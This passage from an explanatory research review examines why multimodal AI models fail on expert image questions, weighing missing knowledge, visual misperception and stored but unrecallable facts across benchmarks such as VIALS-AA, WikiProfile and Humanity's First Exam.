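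| Share of all questions (%) | Species | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 6.4–26.4 | 9.2–22.7 |
| Unknown fact | 50.7–63.8 | 36.8–37.7 |
| Unrecallable fact | 13.0–21.3 | 14.4–21.0 |
| Success (best model) | 20.8 | 34.9 |

Unknown facts are usually the largest group. Their share of the errors is larger than the table's percentages, which are based on all questions, including those the models got right. On the second set, Gemma answered 34.9% of the questions correctly, so its unknown facts, at about 37% of all questions, were about 57% of its errors.

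### Predicting and repairing the failures

Vo and colleagues also tried to predict the outcome before the model wrote anything. For each check, they trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. They scored the probes by the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect probe scores 100, and a random one scores roughly the percentage of cases in the class it is meant to detect.

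| Probe | Average score | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised or not | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Damaged image or unknown entity | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Right or wrong answer after recognition | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Unknown or unrecallable fact | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The two probes concerned with the image worked best on activations at the end of the image, and the other two worked best on activations at the end of the prompt. The last probe was barely better than chance at distinguishing cases where a model lacked a fact from cases where it only needed to be given the name, which are the two cases that matter most for the knowledge view.

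Each question then got a remedy based on the tree's prediction. If the tree predicted a damaged image, GPT-5 produced a cleaner one. For an unknown entity, GPT-5 identified and described the subject. For a fact the original model could not recall, that model named the subject itself and GPT-5 put the name into the question. For an unknown fact, GPT-5 supplied one to three short, relevant facts. The original model then answered again.

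Accuracy rose most for Qwen3-VL on species, by 39.3 points (from 6.3% to 45.6%), and least for Qwen2.5-VL on the other set, by 30.8 points (from 31.5% to 62.3%). In most cases, the supplied facts contributed the largest part of the gain.

### How much the tree shows

The gains from supplied facts are weaker evidence than they look, because a supplied fact can contain the answer. GPT-5 sees the question and the name of the subject, so if the question asks where the moth is native to, the obvious fact to supply is that it is native to Asia and Europe. The model then only has to copy it. That sentence would also correct a model that knew the fact but failed to use it, just as stating the rule corrected Gemini 2.5 Flash in the music test. The chemistry statements that Chen and colleagues used were a stricter test, because the model still had to choose between the options.

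The main comparison of accuracy before and after the remedies also doesn't show how much the sorting contributed, because giving every question a few relevant facts might have helped nearly as much.

The recognition check is lenient. A model that answered yes or no at random would pass one time in 16, and models that recognise a subject only roughly will pass far more often. The wrong names are picked at random from the same broad group, such as other insects, so a model could pass by telling a moth from a beetle without being able to tell the pale tussock moth from similar moths. The check also gives the model the right name, which the original question requires it to find.

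This mostly affects the "unrecallable fact" label. Suppose a model knows where pale tussock moths live but would not recognize one in the photograph. Telling it the name corrects its answer, so the tree labels the error an unrecallable fact, although the model's actual problem was recognizing the moth. The "unknown fact" label is safer, because the model has been told the name and still answers incorrectly. Even then, the model may know the fact and produce it when asked differently (see "Whether a missing fact is absent or stored but out of reach").

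One design choice raises the share of unknown facts and another lowers it. Removing every question that any model could answer from a blank image raises the share, because it removes facts that are easy to guess, which are often common, and leaves rarer ones. The order of the checks lowers the share, because the tree stops at the first failure. A model that can't identify a rare beetle probably also lacks the fact about its habitat, but the tree records only an unknown entity.

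Vo and colleagues call the labels "operational, model-specific diagnostics" and caution against treating them as the true causes of the errors. They also acknowledge that a model can pass the recognition check for a subject but still represent it too coarsely to answer a question about it.

The four models are also small, and by late 2026 some of them were old. The chemistry results suggest that knowledge gaps shrink quickly as models get stronger, so the tree would probably find fewer of them in a frontier model. How many fewer is uncertain, because the questions require much rarer facts than a chemistry textbook contains.

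Photographs of moths and landmarks also differ from disciplinary notation. A discipline has a limited number of conventions, which its textbooks repeat constantly. Facts about individual species, buildings and people are practically endless, and many appear in only a few places. A model that doesn't know the height of a sweet cherry may still read a bass clef perfectly. The tree's results should therefore carry over best to subjects that ask about particular things, such as art history, and much less to music theory or circuits. One of the tree's questions asks which collection a painting belongs to, much like the MMMU question about where *Las Meninas* first hung.

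## The view that reading the image is the main limit

A model can only apply its knowledge and reasoning to what it has extracted from the image. Some researchers therefore suspect that many errors blamed on knowledge or reasoning come from misreading the image. For example, if a model misreads a note and writes little about what it saw, the error can look like a counting mistake.

A model can also misread critical parts of an image and still answer correctly, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in one case in *Do You See Me* (2025), a test of visual perception. Such cases are hard to spot in college-level exams, because these test perception together with reasoning and specialised knowledge. *The Percept-V Challenge* (2025) makes the same criticism of visual benchmarks in general.

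### Simple questions that models still get wrong

One way around the problem is to ask questions that need hardly any knowledge or reasoning. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, 316 of them with an image. One requires counting the coffee mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. Another requires naming the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

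The Google team started with widely shared social media posts about models failing at elementary tasks. From these and other sources they collected 500 pilot questions and sorted them into 23 separate abilities, because broader categories mixed several skills in one question. Each new question then had to test a single ability, so that a wrong answer would show which ability had failed. This removes much, but not all, of the guesswork of labelling transcripts. In the neon question, a model has to both find the third letter and see its colour, and a mistake in either gives the same wrong answer.

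Across the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception. Of all wrong answers, 31% misjudged a position, direction or path in the image, and 23% miscounted objects (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Other visual mistakes accounted for 19%.

Part of the 73% comes from the mix of questions on the exam. Image questions are 58% of the total, so they would account for 58% of the errors even if models found them no harder than text questions. But if visual errors occur only on image questions, the 316 image questions account for at least 73% of the errors and the 228 text questions for at most 27%. Models therefore failed on the average image question about twice as often as on the average text question.

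Extra reasoning before the answer also helped far less on visual questions than on text and symbolic ones, even though the visual questions had more errors left to fix. Thinking longer may help a model catch a slip in its reasoning, but if it has misread a picture and doesn't look again, it will keep reasoning from the misreading. *Look Light, Think Heavy*, the study of multimodal chain-of-thought, found that written steps lowered accuracy at counting objects (see "How much chain-of-thought helps in each discipline").

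The best models make few of these mistakes, with the top five answering 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. They scored 100% on a measure of whether a model can solve each family of four similar questions given several attempts. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer every variant correctly on every attempt. Their errors therefore seem to be occasional failures at tasks they can usually do.

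If visual errors also made up 73% of the top models' mistakes, those models misread about 2.5% to 5% of the image questions. In the product model of accuracy, reading every image correctly would multiply their score on these questions by at most 1.05. Reading simple pictures is therefore not a bottleneck for the best models, although reading dense expert pictures may be.

### What easy questions can't show

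Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also required that people be able to solve it without expertise and that a model's failure look absurd. These rules suit an exam meant to measure reliability, but they make it a poor guide to which kind of error is most common elsewhere.

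The rule against questions that require expertise eliminates nearly all knowledge errors of the kind models make in music theory or organic chemistry. A model can get full marks without knowing what a bass clef means.

The rules also favour visual questions. People see very well and without effort, so a search for tasks that are easy for people and hard for models will turn up many visual ones. Long calculations never qualify, because people find them hard. Even if reasoning were the main cause of errors on college exams, such a search would still find mostly visual failures.

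The exam does show that strong models still misread simple pictures, even when the task requires nothing else. Expert pictures contain more detail, and their meaning often depends on small differences, such as which line a note sits on. Models that sometimes miscount mugs will therefore probably sometimes miscount the lines of a staff.

### Splitting problems into visual and textual steps

In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences tried to find which stage of solving harder problems models are weakest at. They first examined wrong chain-of-thought answers. In logical puzzles, over 80% of the errors came from incorrect reasoning about visual information, and such errors were also common in maths.

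They then had o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, break maths and logic problems into sub-questions, each of which was one step towards the solution. There were two kinds:

- Visual sub-questions require the image. A model might have to say whether two figures are geometrically similar, or detect the pattern that a set of shapes follows.
- Textual sub-questions don't. A model might have to solve an equation that someone has already set up from the figure, or find the rule in a set of numbers.

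On average, models scored about 20 points lower on the visual sub-questions. Across models, scores on the visual sub-questions predicted scores on the original problems better than scores on the textual sub-questions did.

Suppose each problem needs one visual step and one textual step, and a model gets 60% of the visual steps and 80% of the textual steps right, with independent errors. It would solve 48% of the problems. Perfecting the visual step would raise that to 80%, while perfecting the textual step would raise it only to 60%. On these assumptions, the 20-point gap in accuracy makes the visual step the bottleneck by a wide margin.

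The real gap is probably smaller than 20 points, because some of the sub-questions had faults. Human checkers found 93.0% of the maths sub-questions and 88.5% of the logic ones correct. Faults are more likely in the visual sub-questions, since o4-mini had to read the image to write the answer. If half the logic sub-questions were visual and all the faults were in that half, 23% of the visual ones would be faulty. A model that read every image perfectly could then lose up to 23 points on them for disagreeing with o4-mini's misreadings. That is the worst case, and GPT-4.1 had also screened the sub-questions, but the size of the actual effect is unknown.

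The comparison between models is also weak if nearly all of them pass the textual sub-questions, because their scores there would hardly differ and couldn't track anything closely. Such high scores could mean that text is no obstacle, or that o4-mini wrote easy textual questions. The models in the study date mostly from 2024 and 2025, among them GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

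### Where seeing ends and reasoning begins

Answering the visual sub-questions takes more than reading the image. Judging that two triangles are similar, for example, requires perceiving their angles or sides and drawing a conclusion from them. The study defines a visual reasoning error as one a model makes after perceiving the image correctly. Under that definition, the 80% figure for logic puzzles supports the view that reasoning is the main limit. The researchers nevertheless describe the problem as a visual bottleneck, which supports the view that perception is the main limit.

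Some errors can reasonably be described as failures of either perception or reasoning. For example, a puzzle might show three triangles in a row, each rotated a quarter-turn from the one before, and ask for the fourth. A model writes "three identical triangles" and answers that the fourth is the same again. Its description is correct about the triangles' shape and size but leaves out the direction each one points. The model may not have seen the directions, or it may not have thought of rotation.

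A person solving the puzzle alternates between looking and reasoning. If they suspect that the triangles are turning, they look again to check. Which details matter depends on the rule they are testing, so nobody could write down everything relevant about the picture beforehand. A model's vision encoder, by contrast, usually processes the whole image before the reasoning begins. If its output omits the direction of the triangles or represents it only weakly, having the right idea later may not help. The model also tends to attend less to the image as its chain of thought grows (see "Why chain-of-thought helps some tasks and not others").

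Studies differ in what they count as a perception error, which changes the totals. Kelly and colleagues count a misjudged position, direction or path as a perception error, while *Look Light, Think Heavy* classes spatial problems as reasoning tasks. If those spatial errors, 31% of the total, were counted as reasoning errors, visual perception would account for 42% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* instead of 73%. Both studies class counting objects as a perception task.

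Psychologists who test human vision also define perception broadly. *Do You See Me* follows a framework that includes spatial relations, closure (recognising an incomplete shape) and remembering a sequence. *The Percept-V Challenge* uses a similar framework with seven skills. On these definitions, the low scores on visual logic in MMGist, which looked like a weakness in reasoning, might partly reflect a weakness in perception.

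"Visual reasoning" is therefore best treated as a mixed category. Models do worse when an inference depends on a picture than when it depends on text, but this gap doesn't show whether they misread the picture or reasoned badly from it.

### Answering without seeing

A failure to see the image can look like another kind of failure. In one experiment from the same study, the researchers covered critical parts of the images with mosaics, which made the problems impossible to solve. The reasoning models more often wrote that they doubted their reading of the image and their own logic, but they had a limited ability to decline to answer and often answered anyway.

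The model may guess such an answer or base it on what usually appears in pictures of that kind, and an annotator may not notice that the model invented the value.

OpenAI's o3 did better in one of the researchers' examples. It identified the blurred area, zoomed in on it and refused to answer because the image lacked the necessary detail. A model that can crop and enlarge an image can take the second look that the triangle puzzle requires. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 tools, however, it used ones that work on text, such as calculators, more often than ones that would have helped it see.

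### Scientific images with tools

Newer models use image tools, so it is possible to test whether closer inspection solves the problem. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) has 161 questions about scientific images and is based on a test by the company Handshake AI. Models can run code and inspect the image any number of times. Each model attempts every question three times and gets credit for it only if all three answers are correct.

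On 6 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 103 of the 161 questions (64%), two more than GPT-6 Astra. The best models score far higher on MMMU-Pro, at 89%, but the two exams differ in difficulty and MMMU-Pro requires only one correct attempt.

| Model | Right in all three attempts (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 64 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 60 |
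| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45 |

Models that inspected images more did not reliably score higher. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored one point higher. Because these are different models, the comparison can't show how either would have scored with more or less inspection. Artificial Analysis also found that more capable models tend to use fewer tools, perhaps because they see what they need at the first look.

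One question shows how a model can misread an image. The image shows a gel, a slab through which proteins travel at different speeds depending on their size, so a protein's height in the image indicates its molecular weight. The model has to find the faint spot labelled 22 and give its weight range in kilodaltons (kDa). The correct answer is 40–50 kDa.

- GPT-6 Astra opened the image, enlarged it fourfold, looked again and answered correctly in six turns, without measuring anything.
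- Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 18 turns. It cropped and sharpened the region, measured the reference bands and calculated a weight of about 48.7 kDa for the spot, which gives the correct range.
- Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and viewed images 20 times, drawing grids and reference lines. It answered 50–70 kDa.

Grok's measurements were close. It placed the tip of the arrow on the 50 kDa line, and Sonnet calculated that the tip is at 49.7 kDa. But the protein is the spot slightly below the tip. The arrow leads down from the printed "22", which sits at about 53 kDa. Grok apparently read the weight from the label and the arrow instead of from the spot. This is a visual error, as Artificial Analysis says, but better perception alone might not have fixed it, because the model also had to decide what to measure.

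The example also shows that a small error in reading a scientific image can lead to a wrong answer. The spot is about 1 kDa below the boundary between the right range and the wrong one, in an image only 412 pixels wide. A model could describe everything else in the gel accurately and still answer incorrectly.

VIALS-AA doesn't sort failures by cause, and some of its questions require knowledge as well as perception. In one, models must validate FMO controls, which are cell samples stained with every fluorescent dye in an experiment except one. A model that doesn't know what those controls are for could read the plot perfectly and still fail. Han and colleagues did label errors on similar laboratory images and most often found limited visual precision, so perception probably causes a good share of the failures on VIALS-AA too.

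GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro each solved about three quarters of the questions at least once and failed the rest on every attempt. Kimi got 30% of the questions right on some attempts and wrong on others, compared with about 12% for Astra. A model that doesn't know a convention should fail a question that depends on it nearly every time, apart from lucky guesses, but a model that struggles to see a faint detail might read it correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Most of the difference between these two models therefore seems to come from inconsistent reading or reasoning. This is only weak evidence, because recall can also vary between attempts.

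### Comparing text scores with image scores

Another argument for the perception view is that models score lower on questions with images than on questions without them. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *R-Bench* from graduate-level questions in Tsinghua University courses, leaving out those that only tested memory and making the rest six-option multiple choice. OpenAI's o1 answered 69.0% of the text questions and 53.2% of the image questions correctly. GPT-4o scored 53.6% and 33.4%. They concluded that the models were much better at reasoning in language than at reasoning with images.

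The two scores come from different questions, though. The 1,094 text questions cover 108 subjects, the 665 image questions cover 83, and the image questions have no text versions. On the text questions alone, GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 30.4% in its worst department to 68.3% in its best. That 37.9-point spread is almost twice the gap between its text and image scores, so a different mix of subjects could account for much of the gap.

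Guo and colleagues have some evidence that the two sets are equally demanding. On samples of 30 questions from each, o1's thinking time averaged 98.2 seconds on the text questions and 91.7 seconds on the image ones. But thinking time is an awkward measure here, because a picture that is hard to read may prolong a model's reasoning just as a difficult derivation does. The team had discarded every question that o1 could answer with fewer than 2,000 tokens of reasoning (a token is a short piece of text), so the image questions that remained may be the ones with the least legible pictures.

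MuSP-Bench makes a fairer comparison by giving a model the same question in both forms. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 24.5 points lower on it with page images than with typed notation, a larger drop than o1's on R-Bench. This is better evidence that having to read the image lowers accuracy, at least for sheet music.

MMMU-Pro also presents the same questions in two forms, but it changes whether the question appears as text or inside the image, and leaves the diagram unchanged. GPT-4o scored 4.3 points lower when the question was inside the image, and the open model LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored 14.0 points lower. A natural explanation is that the models misread the words.

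Yue and colleagues ran their transcription check on 13 models, GPT-4o among them. They compared each transcript with the original by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. The similarity score is

1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer text)

For nine of the 13 models, transcribing the question before solving it changed accuracy by less than one point. The largest gain was 3.2 points, for InternVL2-40B, and two models did slightly worse.

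Accurate transcription also did not guarantee a good score. LLaVA-OneVision-72B and InternVL2-Llama3-76B transcribed the text about equally well, with similarities of 87.8% and 88.1%, but they answered 24.0% and 38.0% of the questions correctly. The models worst at transcription did have trouble reading the text. LLaVA-NeXT-7B reached a similarity of only 36.6%, and its accuracy of 14.6% was barely above the 12.4% expected from random choice.

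Reading text was therefore not the main difficulty for the stronger models of 2024. But GPT-4o's similarity score of 92.3% still means that about one character in 13 differed. Many of those differences may be harmless, such as spacing, but a single wrong exponent can change an answer. Having the model copy out the question wouldn't fix this, because it would copy the same mistake.

The test also doesn't address the perception view's main claim, which is about diagrams, graphs and photographs. In one example from Yue and colleagues, GPT-4o failed on an unemployment graph with similar, overlapping lines, which may have kept it from telling two categories apart.

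Yue and colleagues trained two versions of Cambrian, an open multimodal model, on the same data with different vision encoders. SigLIP was trained on images paired with text, and DINOv2 on images alone. With the question inside the image, the DINOv2 version scored 17.4% and the SigLIP version 16.7%. They take this as a sign that better visual features would help. But with 1,730 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

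A small difference would also be weak evidence against the perception view, because both versions scored only a few points above random choice. The rest of the model was probably too weak to turn better perception into correct answers.

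## Whether a missing fact is absent or stored but out of reach

Suppose a model can't say which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. It may never have learned this fact, or it may answer correctly when asked where Oasis first played and fail only when the question starts from the club. Both failures count as wrong answers on an exam, and an annotator would attribute both to a lack of knowledge.

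Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that models need different remedies for facts they never learned and facts they stored but fail to recall. A model that never learned a fact needs more training data, more capacity, or a way to look the fact up. A model that has stored the fact needs help recalling it when an ordinary question calls for it.

Vo and colleagues drew a similar line between "unrecallable" and "unknown" facts, but their test can't prove whether a model has stored a fact.

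### Testing whether a model has stored a fact

Calderon and colleagues built a text-only test called WikiProfile. They took its facts from Wikipedia because developers very probably train their models on it. Each fact links two things in an article, such as the Scottish band Love and Money and its bassist, Bobby Paterson.

To test whether a model has stored the fact, the researchers show it the article up to the point where the bassist's name would appear and let it continue. They also show it the same passage followed by a direct question about his name. The model answers without thinking, so it can't work out the name from other facts.

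To find out whether the model knows the fact, they drop the passage and ask four ordinary questions. Two ask for the bassist and two ask for the band. In each pair, one question is worded like the article and the other is worded casually.

The model answers every question eight times, and a grading model marks the answers. The grade of a question is

g = correct answers ÷ (correct + incorrect answers)

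A model has stored a fact if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two passage tasks. It knows the fact if g is above 0.5 on all four ordinary questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions, and the researchers discarded facts for which a web search suggested more than one answer. They tested 13 models on the remaining 2,150 facts.

| Share of the 2,150 facts (%) | Stored | Known without thinking | Known with thinking | Stored but not known without thinking |
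|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.4 | 87.7 | 25.8 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.8 | 84.1 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 35.5 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 40.2 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 63.8 | 23.8 | 32.1 | 40.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 14.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 13.5 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall without it, compared with fewer than 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that reasoning lets a model answer simple factual questions that it otherwise almost never gets right (see "Why chain-of-thought helps some tasks and not others").

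Larger models improved mainly by storing more facts. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of facts the model had not stored fell from 85% to 23%, while the share it had stored but could not recall without thinking tripled.

Vo and colleagues tested the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which on WikiProfile had stored about half of the facts it couldn't recall without thinking. Many of the attribution tree's "unknown facts" may therefore be stored too, though the proportion could be lower because the tree's questions are about different and possibly rarer facts.

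### Which stored facts stay out of reach

Rare facts are harder to recall even when a model has stored them. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones it had stored.

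Recall also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question ran in the same direction as the article and 74% when it ran the other way. But when the questions were multiple choice, the reversed ones were no harder for any of the 13 models and easier for nine. The models could recognise the link in both directions, even if they couldn't always recall it.

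The definitions exaggerate the gap between storing and knowing. A model counts as having stored a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks, but it must answer all four questions correctly to count as knowing it. If a model passed each of the four questions 90% of the time, independently, it would count as knowing only 66% of the facts (0.9⁴). Some of the gap is real, though, because GPT-5 missed 17% of its stored facts on the forward questions alone, which ask for the same answer as the passage tasks.

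The passages, about 100 words long, could also help a model infer an answer it hadn't stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to select facts that nobody could guess from the passage, but they can't rule out that some could be guessed.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) found similar evidence with a much smaller hint, giving 16 open text models only the first token of the correct answer. Among questions with answers longer than one token, the hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, while a random first token lowered accuracy. The models had probably stored the answers to most of the corrected questions, since they also solved them in reasoning attempts without any hint. The hint does carry some information, though, because the start of a name rules out most other names. The hint corrected 40% to 50% of errors in models with 70 billion parameters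 or more, about the same share as in most smaller models.

### Why the remedies differ

*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) separated the two kinds of learning in small models of 410 million parameters, using invented countries and capitals. The researchers first trained one model on 1,000 facts in five forms, including statements, questions and commands, and another on the same facts written only as statements. They then trained both on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements.

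Afterwards, both models could complete almost every new statement. But when the request was a list item ("- Capital of X:"), the model with the varied practice answered 97.7% correctly and the other answered 0%. Quadrupling the training on the new facts left the second model at 0%. Practice with other facts in more forms helped, and still helped considerably (64%) when those facts paired each country with the wrong capital.

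More exposure to a fact may therefore not help a model that has stored it but can't recall it. These models are tiny and the facts are artificial, so the effect is probably less extreme in a frontier model.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models by default don't recall facts stored in their weights as well as they could, and that reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers) can improve their recall.

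Training a model on a new subject can make it worse at recalling facts it learned earlier. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning a model on one domain lowered its score on TriviaQA, an open trivia test, from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its scores on two multiple-choice exams stayed level or rose slightly. The model could apparently still recognise facts that it no longer produced. A developer who fine-tunes a model on music theory should therefore check that it can still recall other facts.

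### Facts about things shown in a picture

A model can also fail to recall a stored fact when the question is about a picture. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) measured this with pictures from Wikipedia and questions that GPT-4.1 wrote about them.

1. The multimodal model sees a picture and has to name what it shows. If it gets the name wrong, the researchers discard the question, so that failures of recognition don't count.
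2. The model then gets a question such as "Who invented the entity shown in the image?" and has to answer in one to five words.
3. The text-only model that it was built on gets the same question with the name instead of the picture.
4. This continues until each pair of models has answered 1,000 valid questions.

Some models, such as GPT-4o, have no separate text-only version, and for them the comparison is presumably with the same model given the name.

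Eleven of the 14 multimodal models recalled fewer facts than their text-only counterparts. The two larger Gemma 3 models scored the same both ways, and the largest Qwen2.5-VL scored four points higher with pictures. Venhoff and colleagues report each drop as a share of the text-only score, which makes the drops look larger than they are in points. For example, the 17.6% drop they list for Mistral's Pixtral-Large is a fall from 68% to 56%, or 12 points.

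With 1,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of about three points, so the drops of two to four points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and the small Qwen2.5-VL could be partly chance. The four LLaVA models, open models that connect an image encoder to an existing language model, dropped by 11 to 18 points, which is too much to be explained by chance alone.

### The two-hop account

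Venhoff and colleagues attribute the drop to the order of a model's processing steps. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. When the input contains a name such as "Perito Moreno Glacier", the early layers add stored facts about it, including that it is in Argentina. Later layers pick out the fact needed to answer the question.

With a picture, the model has to take two steps. It must identify the glacier and then connect it to Argentina. The image encoder's output doesn't resemble the words that the early layers respond to. On this account, a LLaVA model works out what the picture shows only in its middle layers, after the input has passed the layers that look facts up.

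To check this, the researchers trained small classifiers to identify 50 types of pictured object from each layer's activations. In three LLaVA models, the classifiers did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply from the middle layers on. In Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, which lose few or no facts, they did well at every layer.

These results show only that late identification is correlated with poor recall. To test whether late identification causes poor recall, Venhoff and colleagues used a technique called activation patching. For each LLaVA model, they took 100 questions that the text-only version got right and the multimodal version got wrong. They recorded what the text-only version's early layers added while processing the name, and inserted it into the multimodal version's early layers while it processed the picture.

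The multimodal model's input contains no name, so there was no obvious place to insert the patch. The researchers chose the place they estimated would push the answer furthest towards the text-only model's answer. Patching there recovered 35% of the gap on average, compared with 16% for the same patch in a random place. Copying the model's own later processing of the picture back into earlier layers recovered 13%.

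The comparison with random places makes the main method look slightly better than it is. The text-only model's answer, which guided the choice of place, was correct on all of these questions, and the 35% is the result for the best-performing range of layers. On the other hand, training on images had changed the language part of the LLaVA models, so values from the original text-only model may not have suited them. Late identification probably causes some of the lost facts, but the patch left about two thirds of the errors uncorrected.

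*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) also tried copying representations from later layers back into earlier ones. This closed 32% of the performance gap between picture and text versions across several tasks but helped little with factual recall.

### Writing the name down first

If the problem is that the name comes too late, a model should do better when it writes the name before it answers. Venhoff and colleagues reran the benchmark with a chain-of-thought prompt instructing the multimodal model to describe the picture, identify its subject, summarise its knowledge of the subject and then answer. They gave the text-only models a similar prompt without the picture.

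| Accuracy (%) | Direct: name | Direct: picture | Gap (points) | CoT: name | CoT: picture | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-Large | 68 | 56 | 12 | 72 | 71 | 1 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 5 | 45 | 48 | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 4 | 79 | 79 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 16 | 45 | 37 | 8 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | 18 | 46 | 28 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 11 | 35 | 18 | 17 |

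Pixtral-Large gained 15 points with pictures and only 4 with names, so the gap between the two almost disappeared. The prompt supplied no facts, so the model must already have stored most of those it had failed to recall. The smallest LLaVA model got slightly worse, which Venhoff and colleagues attribute to less well-structured answers. A weak model may be unable to use the extra reasoning steps.

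### Does the account hold up?

The main benchmark compares a multimodal model with a text-only model that never went through the image training, so part of the drop could come from facts that this training made inaccessible. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman et al., 2024) avoids this problem by asking the same model each question in text and with a picture. It uses well-known celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos, and counts only subjects that the model identified. All five models did worse with pictures, by 4.3 points for Qwen2-VL and by 17.7 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B. When asked for the spouse or parent of the person in a photograph, models often named the person shown, as if they had identified the person but had no layers left to look up the relative.

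Cohen and colleagues also swapped the internal representation of one picture for that of another partway through processing. LLaVA-1.5-7B named the new subject if they made the swap in the first half of the layers, but a late swap had no effect. The model therefore passes on a picture's identity mainly in the middle layers, which fits the two-hop account.

Another of their results fits less well with the idea that late identification caused the drop. For some subjects, the image representation from the first few layers was already enough for the model to identify the picture, so their drop should have been smaller. Instead, they lost 18.2 points in one model, against 15.4 for the subjects that took longer, and 18.3 against 17.0 in another. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity is available early but doesn't reach the words of the question until later. That would save the explanation,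 but the important step would then be transferring information rather than recognizing the subject.

In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave models a false statement about a subject, such as that a building stands in the wrong country, and kept only cases where the model could recall the true fact. When the question named the subject, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters gave its stored answer 2% of the time and otherwise mostly followed the statement. When a photograph showed the subject, it gave the stored answer 83% of the time. Chain-of-thought did little to change the models' behaviour. They attribute the difference between text and photographs to the model identifying pictured subjects slowly, which leaves it too little time to suppress its stored answer. But Venhoff and colleagues found that this same model identifies pictures early and loses no facts.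 Either the classifiers detect a weaker kind of identification than the model needs, or slow identification explains less than both teams suppose.

The gap also matters less when a model can recall few of the facts. *GraphSeer* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B, a newer open model, on two sets of questions about pictured subjects. The model answered 6% and 11% correctly from the photograph, and only 8% and 14% when the question named the subject. The low scores suggest that it either hadn't stored most of the facts or couldn't recall them even from the name.

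### Do conventions behave like facts?

Most of these studies test facts about particular things, such as bands, buildings and people. None of them tests whether a model that has stored the rules of the bass clef can recall them when shown one, so it is unclear how far the results apply to specialised conventions.

Conventions may be easier to recall, because textbooks repeat them constantly and Calderon and colleagues found that models recall popular facts much more reliably than rare ones. But recall also varies by field in ways that are hard to predict. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) found that models fully recalled 38.7% of items about people, organisations and events but only 6.2% of those about consumer products. It suggests that repeated use of Wikipedia in training may partly explain the gap, and a textbook on circuit notation may not be repeated as often.

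Conventions also differ from encyclopedic facts in how questions test them. WikiProfile's questions are directly about a fact, while a question about a musical interval requires the rule for the clef without mentioning it. In the music test by Rajesh and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered most direct questions about a rule correctly but rarely applied it unless the prompt stated it. By WikiProfile's criteria, that rule would probably count as known.

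The closest thing to a test with symbols uses handwritten digits. In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) gave seven older models sums such as "5 + 17", and the same sums with the first number shown only as a picture. They kept only the cases where the model had identified the digit and could do the sum when the question also stated the digit. The models got 98.7% right when the digit was in the text and 31.3% when it was only in the picture. Reading a clef and applying its rule is a similar task, but newer models are much better at reading digits, and addition requires calculating rather than recalling a fact.

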